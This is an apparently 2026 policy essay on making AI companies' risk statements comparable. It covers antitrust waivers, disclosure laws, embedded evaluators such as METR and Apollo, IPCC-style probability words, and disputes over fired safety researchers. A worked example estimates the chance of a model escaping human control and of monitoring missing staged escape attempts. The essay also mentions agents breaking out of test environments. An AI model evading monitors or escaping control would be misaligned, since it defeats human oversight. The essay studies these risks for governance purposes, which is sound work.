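Congress has written narrow antitrust exemptions before. Under a 1984 law on joint research, extended in 1993 and 2004, companies and standards organisations that notify the government of a project face single instead of triple damages if they lose an antitrust case. Courts must also weigh the project's benefits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 let competitors exchange information about cyber threats. The Defense Production Act goes furthest, giving companies a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones,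 when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive agreement couldn't reasonably achieve the same purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic.

A waiver for AI could borrow from these laws. Congress could list the permitted subjects, such as incidents, test methods and the conditions for stopping a training run, and exclude prices and customers. It could require that an official attend the meetings and that the minutes be published, and let the waiver expire after two years unless renewed. Amodei's reasons for wanting a waiver don't require the companies to agree on what they tell the public. If the waiver excluded public statements, the companies could slow down together while each kept the freedom, and the legal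 duty, to speak for itself. Critics could still object that the largest companies would write rules that smaller ones can't afford to follow, so outsiders would need a say in the rules.

By November, Amodei was emphasizing legislation more. His second essay outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had advocated similar steps for the industry. Amodei also described measures Anthropic was taking alone. He didn't present any of this as a response to the lawsuit, but the plaintiffs had said they would accept this course. *Noerr* protects companies that ask for such a law, even jointly, and a company that slows down because a statute requires it doesn't need its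 rivals' consent.

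## Sharing facts and definitions while keeping judgements separate

Antitrust law gives rivals much more freedom to agree on what a term means than on how fast to build AI. Developers could therefore coordinate part of what they tell the public. To make their statements comparable, they could define a danger in the same way, cover the same period and publish the same kinds of evidence, and then each give its own judgement.

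Developers' public statements about risk are currently hard to compare. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 compilation of leaders' remarks includes Musk's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI "goes bad" and LeCun's dismissal of fears about human extinction as "complete B.S." Musk didn't give a time period or define "bad", so a rival who wanted to respond with a figure wouldn't have known what to estimate. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says outside auditors face the same difficulty because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone can verify or falsify.

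### The Frontier Model Forum's shared terms

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Its technical reports cover how companies set danger thresholds, test for dangerous abilities, choose safeguards and use outside assessors. Under the 2025 agreement, members also privately exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities.

No outsider has the authority to check whether members follow the reports or to see what they exchange. American nuclear operators also keep the information they share through INPO private, but INPO inspects and grades every plant, while the Forum does not inspect or grade its members.

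The Forum's published reports haven't produced a common scale. In 2025 Anthropic ranked its precautions by "AI safety levels", OpenAI sorted dangerous abilities into "high" and "critical", and Google DeepMind used "critical capability levels". When two of these companies each announced that a model was below its threshold, readers couldn't tell whether the thresholds were equally strict.

### The International AI Safety Report

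Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a 2023 summit in Britain, as a rough counterpart to the assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, summarises published research. More than 100 independent experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and several international bodies advised them. Companies can comment on drafts, but the writers decide the text.

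Where experts disagree, the International AI Safety Report describes their positions instead of proposing a compromise. In the 2026 edition, some economists expect new jobs to make up for the ones AI eliminates, while others think automation could greatly reduce employment and wages. In the first edition, from January 2025, some experts thought loss of control was implausible, some thought it likely, and some gave it a modest probability but considered it severe enough to deserve attention. The one-sentence statement on extinction risk from 2023 did not show these differences.

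The writers don't say how many experts hold each view, though, so "some" could mean five people or fifty. A full edition also takes about a year, while the leading companies release new models every few weeks. The editors have published shorter updates in between, but these depend on what companies choose to make public.

### Disclosure laws in California and Europe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessment and explain what part outsiders played. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Developers that don't comply can face penalties.

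The law also bars developers from making a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk from their models, or about how they manage it. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The wording appears to cover exaggeration as well as false reassurance. Because of the exemption, two companies that honestly disagree about a danger could publish very different estimates of it and both comply, but a company that published an estimate it didn't believe would be taking a legal risk.

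California's officials receive documents and don't test models themselves. Companies have published their plans, but the state's first anonymised summary of incidents isn't due until 2027.

The European Union published its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission can enforce with fines. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. Signatories to the safety chapter must assess a set list of dangers, including loss of control, and send a report on each of their most capable models to the Commission's AI Office. They must also give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The full reports are confidential, so the public sees much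 less than the AI Office does.

Even the legal meaning of a frontier model varies. In *Explaining frontier model*, Rijo (2026) notes that EU law uses a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, while California and New York use 10²⁶. A model trained with a third of the states' threshold would count as a frontier model under EU law but not in either state.

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and doesn't want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points. If states add their own requirements, companies' reports will stay comparable only if every company still fills in the same federal form.

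### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei promised outside evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models. He cited the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. A bank can't remove those supervisors, but Anthropic made its promise voluntarily, and no law yet requires it to keep the evaluators.

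Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started to receive this access and would publish its results. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29. They held about fifteen interviews, studied internal data and took no payment.

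They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

Readers didn't see most of the evidence for this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its staff had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible, but the redactions mean outsiders have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see.

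The assessment still revealed how close Anthropic's estimate was to a twofold speed-up, which the company's own statement had not. Anthropic's public report that August described a significant speed-up in its research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. A reader of the public version could easily have assumed a much lower figure.

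METR also disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but its reviewers thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

OpenAI has delivered less. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, arranged a six-week visit starting in early December. Neither visit can finish before 2027.

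Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the group's access isn't comparable. Its staff can read models' unedited reasoning and many records of past tests, but they can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,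 Mowshowitz (2026) thought the programme might satisfy the companies' pledge in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with outside evaluators, but not Altman's promise.

An earlier pilot assessment, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, came closer to comparing companies. It covered the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, and all four gave METR access to their most capable models during the same four weeks. When one evaluator examines several companies over the same period, readers have less reason to attribute any differences to the method.

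### Probability words with fixed meanings

Climate scientists faced the problem of comparable wording decades ago. An IPCC report has hundreds of authors, and "likely" may mean 60% to one and 90% to another. The IPCC therefore gives its main probability words fixed meanings:

| Word | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
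| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors rate their confidence separately from likelihood, on a scale from very low to very high, based on how much evidence they have and how well it agrees. They can therefore call an outcome likely while acknowledging that the evidence is limited.

The definitions help the IPCC's authors more than their readers. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), the psychologists Budescu, Broomell and Por gave 223 volunteers sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability each conveyed. The volunteers interpreted the words as closer to 50% than the IPCC meant, typically putting "very likely" well below 90% and "very unlikely" well above 10%. Their answers also varied widely.

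Letting volunteers look up the definitions did little to correct this. Putting the numbers in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought readers closer to the intended meaning. Budescu and his colleagues later found the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages. The summary of the IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science still put the definitions in a footnote.

These experiments measured understanding, and readers may understand an estimate without believing it. Based on the results, a shared glossary on a website would probably change little, so AI companies should include the numbers in each statement.

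AI companies also need finer distinctions at the low end of the scale. In 2025 Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by two of its models "very low but not negligible", a phrase that METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined. For a catastrophe, that phrase could reasonably describe a chance of 1 in 20 or 1 in 10,000.

### Three companies estimate the same kind of risk

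Suppose three companies agree that each will estimate the chance that, during 2027, one of its own models escapes human control and causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. They break the risk into the same three steps: the model makes a serious attempt, the safeguards fail to stop it, and harm on that scale follows. Each company multiplies its three probabilities to get a central estimate. It also asks its risk staff for their estimates in private and publishes the range covering the middle 80%.

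| Company | Serious attempt | Safeguards fail | Harm follows | Central estimate | Range of staff estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 5% | 20% | 0.2% | 0.05–1% |
| B | 20% | 25% | 20% | 1% | 0.3–4% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 20% | 5% | 2–15% |

All three central estimates count as "very unlikely" on the IPCC scale, although C's estimate is 25 times A's. A joint statement might have given the average, about 2%, which is not what any of the three developers believes.

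The table also shows that companies A and B agree on everything except how often their safeguards would fail, which an evaluator can investigate by staging attempts. If A's monitoring system missed 25 of 100 realistic attempts instead of 5, A's estimate would rise to 1%, the same as B's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes this kind of work, in which evaluators publicly test developers' specific safety claims.

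A regulator can combine the three companies' estimates only because they use the same definition and cover the same period. The chance that at least one company has such an incident must be between 5%, which is C's estimate, and 6.2%, the sum of all three.

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would be a poor way to find out whose figure was right. A year without one would be 99.8% likely if A's figure were correct and 95% likely if C's figure applied to A instead. If the annual risk stayed constant, it would take about 47 such years to favour A's figure by 10 to 1. Companies should therefore also forecast more frequent events. For example, they could forecast how many times their agents will break out of a test environment in the next six months.

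### Freedom to dissent

The range of staff estimates is worth publishing only if staff can give a high number without fearing for their jobs. That fear also makes their silence less informative. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that a researcher at the company has an 80% chance of objecting publicly if it is dangerous and a 10% chance if it isn't. If the researcher says nothing, the listener's estimate should fall to about 5%. If fear of dismissal cuts the chances of an objection to 10% and 1%, the researcher's silence should lower the estimate only to about 19%.

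OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, which The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026, raised this concern. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation, and Jasmine Wang managed safety programmes.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

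The researchers answered in a letter on October 8, denying that they had leaked concerns about OpenAI's latest model to the press or done anything wrong in their dealings with METR. Korbak said he had been told, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." According to Wang, the company said she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and hadn't removed it when she asked. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

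Outsiders can't settle this from what either side has published. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle confidential information, and a dismissed employee has reasons to give a self-flattering account. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the case to end its work with METR, and that auditors would get much more limited access. OpenAI did not end that work, since METR was among the four assessors in November, but critics of the November programme think auditors did get much more limited access.

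But a dismissal can discourage dissent whatever the reason, especially when colleagues don't know what it was. Wang warned that others who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next. OpenAI could address that fear by letting an independent person see the evidence and publish a finding with private details removed.

SB 53 forbids companies to retaliate against safety staff who report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to state or federal authorities, or to people inside the company who can act on it. This protection doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators. Companies that want the public to rely on evaluators should tell staff in writing what they may discuss with evaluators. Under OpenAI's current rules, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance.

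### Shared bias, false precision and the choice of measure

Shared definitions can spread a mistake. In the worked example, all three companies estimate a 20% chance that serious harm follows an escape. If they took that number from the same industry report, an error in the report could make all three totals wrong. Japan's utilities had this problem with their common method of estimating tsunamis.

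The danger is greater if the companies write the definitions themselves. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a reported plan for a body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of American stockbrokers. Giving seats to insurers, independent scientists and critics, and publishing the assumptions so that others could replace them, would reduce the bias but not remove it, because the field is small and evaluators often share the companies' outlook or depend on their goodwill. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before appointing it as an assessor, and Goodfire turned the offer down.

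Numbers can also make a guess look like a measurement. No company has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate 0.2%. Reporting the range of staff estimates helps only a little, since the staff may all be wrong. METR handled the problem better by showing how much its result depended on its method. It estimated Anthropic's acceleration at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

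Vague wording doesn't solve the problem. "Not yet by a factor of 2" sounded modest but conveyed less than "roughly 2, and possibly more" would have. If the evidence can't support even a wide range, companies should say so and publish the test results without a probability.

Stopping companies from choosing favourable measurements is harder. In May 2026, METR (2026) said that a staff survey used in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the company framed the questions. The choice of data also mattered in the November assessment. The estimate of 1.9 came from Anthropic's version of a capability index, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from every developer.

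Laws can reduce this freedom by listing the dangers that every company must assess, as the EU code does. Evaluators can reduce it further by choosing their own tests. METR will set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards models for completing tasks, but it can't choose a different run. Transluce can request more access at any time, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.
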